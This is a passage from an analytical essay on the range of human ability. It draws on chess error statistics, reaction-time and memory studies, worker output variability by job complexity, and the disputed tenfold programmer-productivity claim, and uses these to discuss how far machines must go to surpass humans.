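Luck matters less as the number of moves grows. The expected difference between the two players' total errors grows in proportion to the number of moves, but the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. Zhou and colleagues assume that single errors follow an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. Under that assumption, and with the two averages here, the weaker player makes the smaller error in 39 percent of single-move comparisons but has the smaller total after 30 moves only about 5 percent of the time.

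That is close to the Elo prediction, but the agreement is partly luck. Real errors are more uneven than an exponential curve implies, because these players choose the engine's top move about half of the time and lose nothing when they do. After correcting for this, the stronger player has the smaller total error in only about 80 percent of games. The calculation also treats the two players' errors as independent, but in a real game each player's moves shape the positions the other faces.

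Stronger players probably set harder problems for their opponents. Regan and Haworth's parameters come from games between evenly matched players, so a 2200 player facing a 2700 player may make more errors than the model predicts. Regan and colleagues acknowledge that the model measures only how players respond to the problems they face, and may need to include the problems they create for the opponent. In a sample of 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open, the players' Intrinsic Performance Ratings (IPRs) were higher than their Canadian ratings when the sample included all opponents, but lower when it included only games among players rated at least 2400. We would expect this if weak opponents make it easier to play accurately.

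A move can also create difficulties that don't appear in the engine's value. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish 18 scores as level to within a tenth of a pawn. Players on Lichess had reached them about 16 million times in one month. Even after Park adjusted for players' ratings, results in these positions tended to favor one side, and much the same positions favored the same side in a separate set of accounts. The typical bias was about two percentage points, or only 14 rating points, and it may partly reflect which players choose which openings. But a player who often chose whichever of two "equal" moves was harder for the opponent would get better results without reducing their average error.

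### Weaker players

Regan fitted the line to players rated from 2200 to 2700. Going below 2200 means assuming that it stays straight.

| Rating | Average error by the rule (scaled pawns) | Total over 30 moves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 | 0.050 | 1.5 | just above the fitted band |
| 2700 | 0.057 | 1.7 | fitted |
| 2200 | 0.089 | 2.7 | fitted |
| 1600 | 0.128 | 3.8 | outside the band, but with some data |
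| 1200 | 0.154 | 4.6 | extrapolation |
| 800 | 0.180 | 5.4 | extrapolation |

If the rule holds this far, a beginner's average error is 3.6 times that of a player rated 2800. The median player on FIDE's September 2025 list has an average error only about 2.5 times Carlsen's, even though Carlsen's expected score in a game between them is about 650 times the other player's.

The linear rule slightly underestimates the error of players rated 1600, who lost 0.137 scaled pawns per move in their own games, compared with the predicted 0.128. They chose Rybka's top move 43 percent of the time, while players rated 2700 chose it 56 percent of the time. The 2700 players therefore chose the engine's move 1.3 times as often, but the 1600 players' average error was 2.4 times as large. Even on a scale with a true zero, the ratio depends on whether we count successes or measure mistakes.

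Evidence for a linear fit is mixed at ratings below 1600. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) reports a strong linear fit between 1600 and 2700, but a curve once the data extend from 1000 to 2800. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3*, which uses games from 2010 to 2019, reports that a straight line fits average error well at ratings as low as about 1200, but that the share of moves matching the engine's first choice follows a curve.

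Part of the problem is that ratings below 2000 were too spread out until FIDE corrected them in 2024. The University at Buffalo applied the same correction to the older data. This straightened the curve for matching moves but made the line for average error fit worse, so stretched ratings can't be the whole explanation. The choice of scale doesn't much change the gap between weak and strong players. A player listed at 1000 before the correction has a predicted error of 0.167, which falls to 0.141 if the player is moved to 1400. Either figure is about three times the error of a player rated 2800.

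### Endgames with known answers

All these figures rely on an engine's evaluation of each move. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) avoided this in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* by studying positions that computers have solved completely. For any position with six or fewer pieces, a *tablebase* lists whether White wins, Black wins or the game is drawn with perfect play. Programmers build these tables by working backwards from positions where the game is over. A blunder in this study is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

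Anderson and colleagues analyzed 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server, where each player had three minutes for the whole game, and 880,000 decisions by strong players in international tournaments. They measured the difficulty of a position by its *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. For example, if a player has a winning position and 6 of the 20 legal moves would give up the win, the blunder potential is 0.3.

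The difficulty of a position strongly affected how often players blundered. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, the weakest players blundered less often in one group of positions than the strongest players did in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether an amateur would blunder. Half of the decisions in the sample were blunders, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The program reached 75 percent using only the difficulty of the position, 55 percent using only the two players' ratings, and 53 percent using only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve the result.

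Skill matters more than this result might suggest. How well a factor predicts a single decision depends on how much that factor varies in the sample, and the positions varied enormously. When Anderson and colleagues compared players in exactly the same position, ratings alone gave 62 percent accuracy. A 600-point rating gap adds little to predictions about one move, but over a whole game it predicts a score of 97 percent for the stronger player.

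The study also contains evidence of large differences in skill. In its simplest model, players are a fixed number of times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit for that number was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. In a position where half of the moves are blunders, the amateurs would blunder once in 16 decisions and the tournament players once in 101, more than a sixfold difference. Some of the difference is probably due to the amateurs' three-minute limit, but it is far larger than the differences in average error between the groups that Regan and Haworth studied. Unlike a blunder rate, which counts only moves that change the result, average error also includes the many small mistakes that players at every level make.

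Some endgame positions occurred thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could plot the blunder rate against rating for each one. In most positions the rate fell as ratings rose, but in several it stayed flat, and in a few the stronger players blundered more often. Deliberate risk-taking can't explain those cases, because the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win gained nothing. Perhaps stronger players have learned a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, but Anderson and colleagues did not test this.

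### The distance from perfect play

A player who made no errors would have an IPR of 3571. Regan argues that a rating ceiling below 3600 is reasonable. If a player rated 2800 drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, their expected score would be 0.01. That corresponds to a gap of 798 points, so the perfect opponent's rating could not exceed 3598.

If the estimated ceiling is about right, Carlsen, whose rating had fallen to 2804 by December 2026, is about 770 points below perfect play and 2,000 points above a beginner. The human range then covers more than 70 percent of the distance from beginner to perfect play. In Yudkowsky's drawing, by contrast, nearly all of the line lies beyond Einstein. Chess may be unusual because it has fixed rules and a maximum possible level of play.

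The estimate of 3571 is shaky, though. It extends the line almost 900 points beyond the strongest group in the data. It also defines perfect play as agreement with Rybka 3 at depth 13. Rybka's strength at that depth is between 2650 and 2700, according to an estimate based on the judgment of Larry Kaufman, who helped design the program. Rybka would make no errors by this standard, so it would earn an IPR of 3571 while playing at grandmaster strength. A truly perfect player would score lower because it would sometimes reject Rybka's choice. Other engines would give different ceilings because each scores positions on its own scale, which needs its own conversion into ratings.

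Engine ratings have since reached the supposed limit. The University at Buffalo's *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* lists Stockfish 16 at 3544, and *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) puts Stockfish at approximately 3600. These ratings don't refute the draw argument, because engines get them mainly from games against other engines. Ratings from separate pools are not directly comparable, so an engine rated 3600 is not necessarily 800 points better than a human rated 2800.

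The reference article *Elo rating* notes that a strong enough engine playing White should be able to force a draw from the starting position even against perfect play, because its errors are too small to lose the game. Once engines can do this, their ratings reveal little about how many mistakes they still make, so the ratings don't show that engines are close to perfect. The draw argument for humans is also limited, because nobody knows how often a 2800 player would draw against a perfect opponent.

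The gap between the best humans and the best engine is easier to measure. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16, which they rate at over 3550, to score 11.6 million decisions from tournament games between 1985 and 2021. The top 20 players of each year, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65 made half of these decisions, and their opponents made the other half. The main measure was accuracy, a percentage that reaches 100 when every move matches the engine's choice. It avoids the problem of large centipawn losses in games already decided.

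The top players' share of optimal moves rose by only around 2 percent from the mid-1990s to 2010, although engines became far stronger in that period and players trained with them. Bilalić and colleagues found no clear improvement among the top 20 after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic or the spread of faster games. The best juniors, however, improved suddenly around 1999, after personal computers and the internet had made strong engines and game records widely available.

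Some of the best players have averaged 97 percent accuracy over a year, but Stockfish is still about 700 Elo points stronger than Carlsen, and by the Elo formula it would score 98 percent against him. The median player on FIDE's list is also about 700 points below an international master.

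## Laboratory tests measured in seconds and items

Chess ratings reflect years of practice as well as ability. Psychologists have also tested people on tasks that take a second or two and need only a few minutes of instruction. The scores are times or counts, so ratios between them are meaningful.

IQ scores have no true zero, so such ratios between them aren't meaningful. Jensen (2006) adds in *Clocking the Mind* that test writers control the shape of the distribution by choosing how many easy and hard questions to include, and that they usually aim for a bell curve.

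The psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to find a true zero for intelligence. The average and standard deviation of children's test scores both rise with age, so he extended the curves back to the age at which the standard deviation would be zero, which was in the last months before birth. On the resulting scale, a newborn has about a tenth of the intelligence of a ten-year-old, and a ten-year-old has about two thirds of the intelligence of a 20-year-old. Jensen doubts the method's assumptions that units are equal at every age and that the tests measure the same trait in small children and adults.

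### The elementary tasks

In a *simple reaction time* test, people press or release a button as soon as a light appears. In a *choice reaction time* test, one of several lights comes on, and each light requires a different response. Reaction time rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of possible lights doubles, which is known as Hick's law. In one of Jensen's experiments, 25 university students took about 304 milliseconds (ms) with a single light and 26 ms more for each doubling, which comes to about 382 ms with eight lights.

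*Inspection time* is the shortest exposure at which a person can reliably tell which of two lines is longer. An experimenter flashes the lines and covers them almost at once with a masking pattern. The speed of the person's response does not affect the score.

Two other tasks measure short-term memory. In *memory scanning*, people see a short list, then a single item, and decide as fast as they can whether the item was on the list. Each extra item adds a fixed amount of time to the decision. *Digit span* is the longest string of digits a person can repeat after seeing or hearing it once.

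Jensen describes an analysis in which the psychologist Patrick Cavanagh compared seven kinds of item, including digits, words and random shapes, across 45 studies. The more slowly people scanned a kind of item, the fewer they could hold in memory, and scanning a full memory took about a quarter of a second whatever the items were. These are group averages, so they don't show that an individual who scans quickly also has a long span.

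### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, whose name is now on the most widely used intelligence tests, published *The Range of Human Capacities* in 1935. Stephenson (1936), in a review of the book, reports that Wechsler examined some ninety studies, with samples from about 200 people to nearly 100,000. For each trait, Wechsler imagined 1,000 people ranked by score, dropped the first and last because they were the most likely to be errors, and divided the 999th person's score by the second's. He preferred this ratio to the standard deviation because few of the distributions followed a bell curve.

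The ratios were small. Wechsler found 1.28 for the height of American soldiers, 1.86 for pulse rate and 2.44 for body weight. The performance ratios were 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning task. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we usually believe, and that even a genius is only slightly more capable than a merely superior person.

Some of the ratios don't belong on the list. Wechsler gives 1.04 for body temperature, but a 4 percent range in kelvins would be about 12 degrees, which nobody could survive, so the figure must come from a scale with an arbitrary zero. His 2.30 for IQ is also doubtful. In 1935, testers usually calculated IQ by dividing mental age by actual age. Mental age has a zero, but nobody has shown that a year of mental growth at age four equals a year at age twelve. Wechsler also thought that the ratios clustered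 at powers of 1.26, and he had earlier proposed the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72, as their upper limit. Stephenson suspected him of looking for perfection in the numbers.

Stephenson's main objection concerns what one counts. On the intelligence test that University College London gave to applicants, the second-lowest and second-highest of 1,000 scorers got 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson argued that a longer exam with more questions would widen the gap. It would increase the difference between the scores, but the ratio would stay at 8 if each person kept answering at the same rate.

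The time limit on each question matters more. Suppose one person takes an average of 40 seconds per question and another takes 60, and each person's times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. By Wechsler's method, they differ by a factor of 1.5. If the examiner allows 40 seconds per question, the faster person solves half of 400 questions and the slower person solves about nine, so their scores differ by a factor of 22, even though both measures have a true zero.

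### What recent samples show

Modern studies report standard deviations instead of Wechsler's ratio, but one can be converted to the other. If scores follow a bell curve, the people ranked second and 999th out of 1,000 are each about 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. A coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 12 percent therefore corresponds to a ratio of about 2, and one of 20 percent to a ratio of nearly 4.

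*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of 1,469 adults in New Zealand and a smaller group in California, and lists the results of earlier large studies. *Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank* (Lyall, Cullen and colleagues, 2016) analyzes tests from a British health study of about half a million people, nearly all aged 40 to 70.

| Task and sample | People | Mean | SD | Coefficient of variation |
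|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time, New Zealand | 1,469 | 231 ms | 27 ms | 12% |
| Simple reaction time, California | 189 | 238 ms | 28 ms | 12% |
| Simple reaction time, earlier study, ages 17 to 65 | 107,413 | 261 ms | 47 ms | 18% |
| Simple reaction time, earlier study, age 55 | 900 | 358 ms | 120 ms | 34% |
| Deciding whether two symbols match, UK Biobank | 19,327 | 548 ms | 103 ms | 19% |
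| Number memory, UK Biobank | 48,335 | 6.7 digits | 1.3 digits | 20% |

The New Zealand figures imply a ratio of about 2, from 153 ms to 309 ms. The true ratio is probably somewhat larger, because the slow tail is longer than a bell curve's. Eight of the 1,469 people averaged more than 350 ms, so the second-slowest person in 1,000 would too.

The coefficient of variation for simple reaction time differs nearly threefold between the samples. Age can't explain this, since everyone in the sample with the widest spread was 55. That study gave each person only 20 trials, but this can't explain the difference either, because with the trial-to-trial variation that Woods and colleagues list for it, chance would shift a person's average by only about 20 ms. Equipment and the choice of participants are more likely causes. Woods and colleagues dropped several dozen people who had performed poorly or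 inconsistently, which would narrow the spread in their sample.

Delays in computer equipment can distort comparisons of reaction times. Francis Galton recorded times of 181 to 189 ms in the 1880s and 1890s, and some later authors took the longer times in modern studies as a sign that people had become slower and less intelligent. But Woods and colleagues note that computers can add up to 100 ms. Their own screen and mouse added 18 ms, and without this delay their youngest participants averaged 200 ms, not far from Galton's figures. Equipment delays may also affect comparisons between groups. Talboom, De Both and colleagues (2021), in *Two separate, large cohorts reveal potential modifiers of age-associated variation*, tested 75,666 people over the internet and found that men were 34 ms faster than women. That gap is larger than the standard deviation for the whole New Zealand sample. Woods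 and colleagues found no difference between the sexes.

Part of the spread in symbol-matching scores is noise. According to *Cognitive ability and risk of death from lower respiratory tract infection*, each person's score is the average of only four trials. When people repeated the test about four years later, their two scores correlated at 0.54. Counting only the variation that persisted lowers the coefficient of variation from 19 to about 14 percent, which gives a Wechsler ratio of about 2.3. Wechsler's small ratios therefore hold up fairly well for ordinary adults after eighty years.

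These differences would be larger if the samples included everyone. Jensen estimates that the simple reaction times of people with intellectual disabilities are 300 to 400 ms longer than those of university students, who typically average 200 to 300 ms. The group averages alone differ by a factor of two or more.

### How differences grow with complexity

Jensen proposed that people differ more in learning and performance as tasks become more complex, and he called this the first law of individual differences. A task is more complex when, for example, people must attend to more items, make more decisions or retrieve more facts from memory.

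Jensen's explanation is that a slower person takes proportionally longer on every step, so the gap between people grows in proportion to the number of steps. He infers this from plots of a slow group's average times on many tasks against a fast group's, in which the points fall close to a straight line. If one person takes 300 ms on a task and another takes 400, a task with three times as much processing would take them 900 and 1,200 ms, widening the gap from 100 ms to 300.

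But the ratio between them is 1.33 in both cases. Jensen's law is about absolute differences, and multiplying everyone's times by the same number changes neither Wechsler's ratio nor the coefficient of variation. If slow people are slower by the same factor at everything, longer tasks will not show a wider human range when it is measured as a ratio.

Ratios between people's times do widen as decisions take longer, if part of the time is the same for everyone. Signals take time to travel from the eye to the brain and from the brain to the finger, and this is a larger share of a simple reaction than of a complicated one. Suppose this travel takes 150 ms for each of two people, and deciding takes one of them 80 ms and the other 120 ms. Their totals are 230 and 270 ms, a ratio of 1.17. If both decisions take five times as long, the totals are 550 and 750 ms, and the ratio rises to 1.36. It can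 never exceed 1.5, the ratio between the decision times.

The ranking of people also changes as tasks become more complex. Jensen reports that simple reaction time shares about 80 percent of its reliable variation with two-choice reaction time, but only about 50 percent with eight-choice. Harder tasks therefore also measure an ability that simple ones mostly don't, and people may differ substantially in it.

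### Training one memory to hold 79 digits

Jensen finds that most adults' reaction times improve very little after their first 10 or 20 practice trials, and that their ranking at that stage is close to their ranking after hundreds or thousands more. Offers of up to 20 dollars for better inspection times had no effect. Digit span is less fixed than it looks in ordinary tests.

In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon describe an undergraduate, SF, who began with an ordinary memory span of seven digits. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second. If SF recalled them correctly, the next string was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. He practiced for about an hour at a time, several days a week, and after more than 230 hours he could repeat 79 digits.

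SF's number memory improved elevenfold, while UK Biobank figures imply a Wechsler ratio of less than 4 for number memory among thousands of people. By those figures, SF finished more than 50 standard deviations above the mean. This estimate is rough because the two tests differ in format, but no plausible adjustment would bring SF into the normal range.

SF, a keen runner, had learned to hear groups of three or four digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. He then arranged these groups into larger ones. This did not enlarge his short-term memory. When the researchers switched to consonants, his span dropped to about six.

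Later training studies fit this explanation. Another runner, Dario Donatelli, raised his span from 8 to 104 digits in about 800 hours. Jong-Sung Yoon, Ericsson and Donatelli reported in 2018 that his span had fallen to 10 after about 30 years without practice, then rose to 19 within a few more days of testing. Competitors at memory championships have recalled several hundred digits at the same speed. In a 2016 review of 87 publications, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme found that people who train their working memory get better at similar memory tasks, but found no convincing evidence that they get better at reasoning, reading or arithmetic.

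These results don't fully fit either view of the human range. The capacity that training didn't change varies little between people, as Wechsler would expect. But training raised scores on the task, which are what a machine would have to match, far above any in a large untrained sample. A survey of people who have never practiced can therefore badly underestimate the top of the range, even on a task as simple as repeating digits. The training studies followed only a few people closely, so they provide little evidence about how much people in general would differ after the same training.

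### Running and other physical comparisons

Physical performance also has natural units. AI Impacts estimates that mediocre runners take twice as long as the fastest over 100 metres and four times as long over a mile. It gives no source for either figure, but we can check both against known times. Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, so a mediocre runner would take about 19 seconds, which is plausible for an untrained adult. Hicham El Guerrouj ran a mile in 3 minutes 43 seconds in 1999. Four times that is nearly 15 minutes, which is the pace of a brisk walk. A runner who needs 10 minutes takes 2.7 times as long as El Guerrouj.

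Even with that correction, the ratio is larger over the longer distance because a mile requires endurance, which untrained people mostly lack and training greatly improves. Distance alone wouldn't change the ratio, since someone who ran every metre at half of Bolt's speed would be half as fast over any distance. As with digit span, the range is wider where practice can improve performance more.

The choice of population also affects the measured range of physical traits. AI Impacts says human height can vary by a factor of about four, and commonly varies by about 1.5, while Wechsler's ratio is 1.28. Wechsler's sample contained only soldiers, all adult men fit enough to serve, and he excluded the extremes.

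### From reaction times to the human range

These results are arguably evidence of a narrow human range because they depend so little on training. Someone who has never played chess can't show a talent for it, but almost everyone gets close to their best reaction time within minutes. If the basic speed of people's brains differs by a factor of only two or three, that fits Yudkowsky's view that human minds share one design with small variations, and it counts against the idea that exceptional people think hundreds of times faster than others.

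Simple laboratory tests leave much of the variation in complex performance unexplained. In UK Biobank, reaction time correlated at only −0.18 with scores on a short reasoning test, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation. Number memory correlated at 0.39, accounting for 15 percent. The tests were brief, and allowing for the unreliability of both measures would strengthen the correlation for reaction time to about −0.3. Jensen cites correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 between reaction times and intelligence tests, but even the strongest of these leaves about half of the variation unexplained. He also accepts that persistence and ambition, which hardly affect reaction time, may be crucial for achievement over a lifetime.

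Even a perfect correlation would show only that the same people lead on both measures, not how far ahead they are on each. Two people's reaction times could differ by a factor of 1.5 while their scientific output differs by a factor of 100.

Physical limits also compress the ratios. Jensen puts the floor for human reaction time near 150 ms and treats anything faster as a guess made before the light came on. Nobody can therefore be three times as fast as the New Zealand average of 231 ms. Reaction time has a true zero, but zero may be the wrong starting point for comparing people. If we measure only the time above the floor, the average falls to 81 ms while the standard deviation stays at 27 ms, so the coefficient of variation rises from 12 to 33 percent.

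Jensen's theory explains how small differences in speed could produce large differences in what people can do. Information in short-term memory fades within seconds, so someone who works through a problem slowly loses some of it before finishing and has to start again. Beyond a certain complexity, they fail however much time they have. Near that limit, a person may almost never solve a problem that someone slightly faster solves almost every time. In support, Jensen reports a test in which people had to verify 14 kinds of short statement. The kinds that took university students longest tended to be the ones that eight- and nine-year-olds most often got wrong without a time limit, with a correlation of 0.70.

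Complex work also involves many linked steps, so small advantages at each step can multiply. Neither mechanism proves that people vary widely on complex tasks, but together they make the small laboratory ratios a poor guide to how much people vary on those tasks.

These ratios are even less useful for predicting how long machines take to cross the human range. A simple electronic circuit responds to a light in far less than a millisecond, and since the 1940s computers have stored much longer strings of digits than SF could recall. Machines passed the whole human range on both tasks decades before they could hold a conversation.

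## Output records of workers in simple and complex jobs

Employers and psychologists have counted what people produce over weeks and months of ordinary work. Industrial psychologists published output figures for silk weavers in 1920, butter wrappers in 1946 and chocolate dippers in 1951.

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, pooled these records to test whether workers differ more in complex jobs. They measured this as SDp, the coefficient of variation of output. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) say in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* that the SDp averages draw on every available study that measured or counted the output of different employees. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, list machine operators, mail handlers, file clerks and proofreaders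 among the simpler jobs, and attorneys and physicians among the most complex.

Hunter and colleagues graded jobs by how much information the worker has to process. The standard deviation of output as a percentage of mean output (SDp) was about 19 percent in low-complexity jobs (unskilled and semi-skilled work), 32 percent in medium-complexity jobs (skilled work) and 48 percent in high-complexity jobs (managerial and professional work). It was considerably larger in sales.

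These percentages include two corrections, one that lowers them and one that raises them. The first removes measurement error. One week's count partly reflects good days, bad days and broken machines, which makes workers look more different than they are. Suppose the raw SDp is 20 percent, and workers' counts in one week correlate at 0.64 with their counts in another. Then 64 percent of the variance comes from lasting differences between workers. Multiplying the raw SDp by the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8, gives a corrected SDp of 16 percent.

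The second correction accounts for people missing from the records because employers turn away weak applicants and dismiss weak workers. If the workers in this example are 80 percent as spread out as the applicants were, dividing 16 by 0.8 brings the figure back to 20. The published percentages therefore describe everyone who applies for a job, including people no employer would keep, and the people doing the work vary less than that.

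### From percentages to ratios

In a low-complexity job, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 119 percent of the average and a worker one standard deviation below produces 81 percent, a ratio of 1.5. The table gives the same comparison for other jobs and for workers at the extremes. Because the bell curve doesn't fit complex jobs, the table also includes figures from a lognormal curve with the same SDp.

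| Job complexity | SDp | One SD above ÷ one SD below | 99th ÷ 1st percentile, bell curve | 99th ÷ 1st percentile, lognormal | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| High | 48% | 2.8 | none | 8.3 | 2.1 to 2.9 |

If output followed a bell curve with an SDp of 48 percent, the worker at the 1st percentile would produce minus 12 percent of average output, and about one worker in 50 would produce less than zero. A bad lawyer can do harm, but the number of cases a lawyer handles can't be negative. Daniel and Todd note that Hunter and colleagues found the bell curve plausible for jobs of low and medium complexity but not for highly complex ones. The lognormal ratio of 8.3 is only an illustration, because Daniel and Todd warn that it is rarely possible to tell from data which skewed curve is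 right.

Much of the gap between the best and worst workers comes from how little the worst produce. On the bell curve for medium-complexity jobs, a worker at the 99th percentile produces 1.7 times the average, and one at the 1st percentile produces about a quarter of it. Even in professional jobs, the 99th percentile is only two or three times the median. A machine that matched the median professional and doubled its output every year would reach the 99th percentile in 13 to 18 months, though getting from the 1st percentile to the median could take longer.

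Daniel and Todd estimate that the top 1 percent of workers account for 3.0 percent of total output in low-complexity jobs and 3.7 percent in medium-complexity ones. Both figures appear to be about double the correct values. By their own calculation, the 99th percentile in medium-complexity jobs is 1.7 times the median and the 99.99th is 2.2 times. If the top 1 percent of workers each produce about twice the average, they account for about 2 percent of the total, not nearly 4 percent. A normal distribution gives about 1.5 percent for low-complexity jobs and 1.85 percent for medium-complexity ones. Daniel and Todd use the 3.7 percent figure to argue that output in ordinary jobs is nearly as concentrated as the authorship of scientific papers, where they put the top 1 percent's share at 4.0 percent. With the 1.85 percent figure, authorship is about twice as concentrated as output in those jobs.

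### Why complex jobs have a wider spread

Jensen's account of reaction times does not explain this pattern. It predicts that absolute gaps widen while SDp stays the same, but here SDp more than doubles.

One possible reason is that simple jobs limit how much a fast worker can produce. A mail carrier who finishes the route early has no more mail to deliver, and a machine operator can't work faster than the machine. Someone who writes contracts or designs bridges has more room to do better or worse than colleagues.

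Advantages may also multiply across the steps of a complex job. With lognormally distributed output, increasing the spread in output from 19 to 48 percent would take about 2.4 times as many steps if the same people were better at every step, and nearly six times as many if skill at one step were unrelated to skill at the others. Either ratio is plausible for a physician compared with a file clerk, but nobody has counted the steps in either job.

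Another explanation is that intelligence matters more in complex work. Schmidt and Hunter report that scores on tests of general mental ability correlate with job performance at 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs, 0.40 in semi-skilled jobs and 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs. With a correlation of 0.58, a person one standard deviation higher in ability should perform 0.58 standard deviations better. In a professional job, that improvement equals 28 percent of average output, while the same difference in ability equals 8 percent in a semi-skilled job.

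Ability can't fully explain why output varies more in complex jobs. With its contribution removed, SDp is still about 39 percent in professional jobs and 17 percent in semi-skilled ones. Other factors, such as experience, persistence or luck, must also affect output more in complex jobs.

The correlations may be too high as well. Bishop (1987), in *Information Externalities and the Social Payoff to Academic Achievement*, analyzed test scores and supervisors' ratings for 31,399 workers, mostly in clerical, technical and manual jobs. Among people doing the same job at the same firm, those who scored one standard deviation higher on tests of both general and mathematical achievement had ratings only 0.17 standard deviations higher. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at about 0.6. Correcting for this disagreement between supervisors raises 0.17 to 0.22, still well below the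 0.51 that Schmidt and Hunter give for jobs of medium complexity.

Part of the difference arises because Bishop held schooling, experience and other factors constant, but Schmidt and Hunter's figure also depends on corrections for unreliable ratings and for applicants who were never hired. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* disputes how earlier researchers made such corrections. Its criticism concerns correlations, not SDp, but Hunter and colleagues' estimates of SDp involve the same two kinds of correction.

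### Few counts for the most complex jobs

Bishop also compiled estimates of how much output varies from 49 published and 8 unpublished papers covering 94 jobs. The coefficient of variation averaged 14 percent for semi-skilled factory workers on hourly pay, 17 percent for routine clerical workers and 26 percent for clerical workers who make decisions. It was 30 percent for sales clerks and 63 percent for high-level sales staff. These figures support the claim that output varies more in complex jobs, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because Hunter helped Bishop find the studies.

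Bishop had no output counts for several skilled occupations. The figures for technical jobs (36 percent), managers (33 percent) and craft workers (27 percent) come from managers and engineers who estimated how much their subordinates differed, and such estimates may exaggerate or hide real differences. Bishop's 33 percent for managers is also well below the 48 percent that Hunter and colleagues found for managerial and professional jobs together. The gap may reflect different corrections or a different choice of studies, but either way the estimate for complex work is the least secure of the three.

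Output counts also leave out quality, which is a bigger problem in complex jobs. A count of wrapped packs measures most of what a butter wrapper does, but a count of patients seen doesn't show whether the physician diagnosed them correctly. If the best physicians work slowly and carefully, the count will understate their lead over other physicians or even rank them lower.

Sales figures have the advantage of measuring something the employer wants. An SDp of 63 percent means a salesperson one standard deviation above the mean sells 4.4 times as much as one who is a standard deviation below it. But sales also depend on the territory, the product and which customers call, so differences between salespeople don't explain all of that ratio.

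The age of the data is another reason for caution. Few firms still employ file clerks, and software now does part of the work in many of the remaining jobs. These records are too old to show whether software has narrowed or widened the differences in output between workers.

### Piece rates and hourly pay

Workers' output could differ partly because some try harder than others. Hourly workers earn the same however fast they work, while workers on piece rates earn less if they slow down. If effort explained much of the variation in output, that variation should be smaller under piece rates.

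In 1983, Schmidt and Hunter found a smaller SDp (the standard deviation of output as a percentage of the mean) among piece-rate workers than among hourly workers, and concluded that incentive pay makes workers' output more alike. Schmidt later found that the difference disappears after correcting for measurement error, because the output counts of hourly workers contained more random variation.

Suppose, for example, that lasting differences in workers' output have a standard deviation of 16 percent of mean output under both systems. Random ups and downs have a standard deviation of 12 percent under hourly pay but only 6 percent under piece rates. Because variances add, the observed SDp is 20 percent for hourly workers and about 17 percent for piece-rate workers, even though the lasting differences are identical.

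Incentive pay may therefore make each person's output steadier without narrowing the gap between slow and fast workers. This is evidence against the idea that the gap comes mostly from slacking, but it doesn't separate ability from motivation, since people on piece rates can still differ in how much they care about earning more.

### Do programmers differ tenfold?

Programming is the job for which people most often claim enormous differences between workers. Daniel and Todd mention a report in which a Google executive said the best programmers' work was worth 300 times as much as the average programmer's. The claim that programmers also differ enormously in how much they produce goes back to an experiment that was about something else.

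*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, reports an experiment on whether programmers fix errors faster when they can use a computer directly. In 1968 many programmers still handed their work to an operator and waited for the results. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one that evaluated algebraic equations and one that found the only path through a maze. They debugged one program at a terminal and the other through a simulated offline system that took two hours to return each result.

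Working at the terminal was faster, but Sackman and colleagues were more struck by the differences between people. Debugging the algebra program took one programmer 170 hours and another 6, the famous ratio of 28 to 1. The ratio for the maze program was 26 to 1. Writing time varied by 16 to 1 for the algebra program and 25 to 1 for the maze program, and the length of the finished programs varied by 6 to 1 and 5 to 1.

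Dickey, in *Programmer Variability*, reexamined the original data and found that the two programmers behind the 28-to-1 ratio had worked under different conditions. The slower one used the offline system and wrote in machine language, which spells out each elementary operation of the computer, while the faster one used a terminal and a high-level language. The recorded hours also included time spent waiting for results, so part of the slower programmer's 170 hours was the offline system's delay. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed a range of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves.

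*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) made a smaller correction to the 28 to 1 ratio. Separating the online and offline groups reduced it to 14 to 1, and leaving out the people who used machine language reduced it to 9.5 to 1. That is still about a tenfold difference, but it depends on a handful of people, and the largest ratios usually came from a single very slow person.

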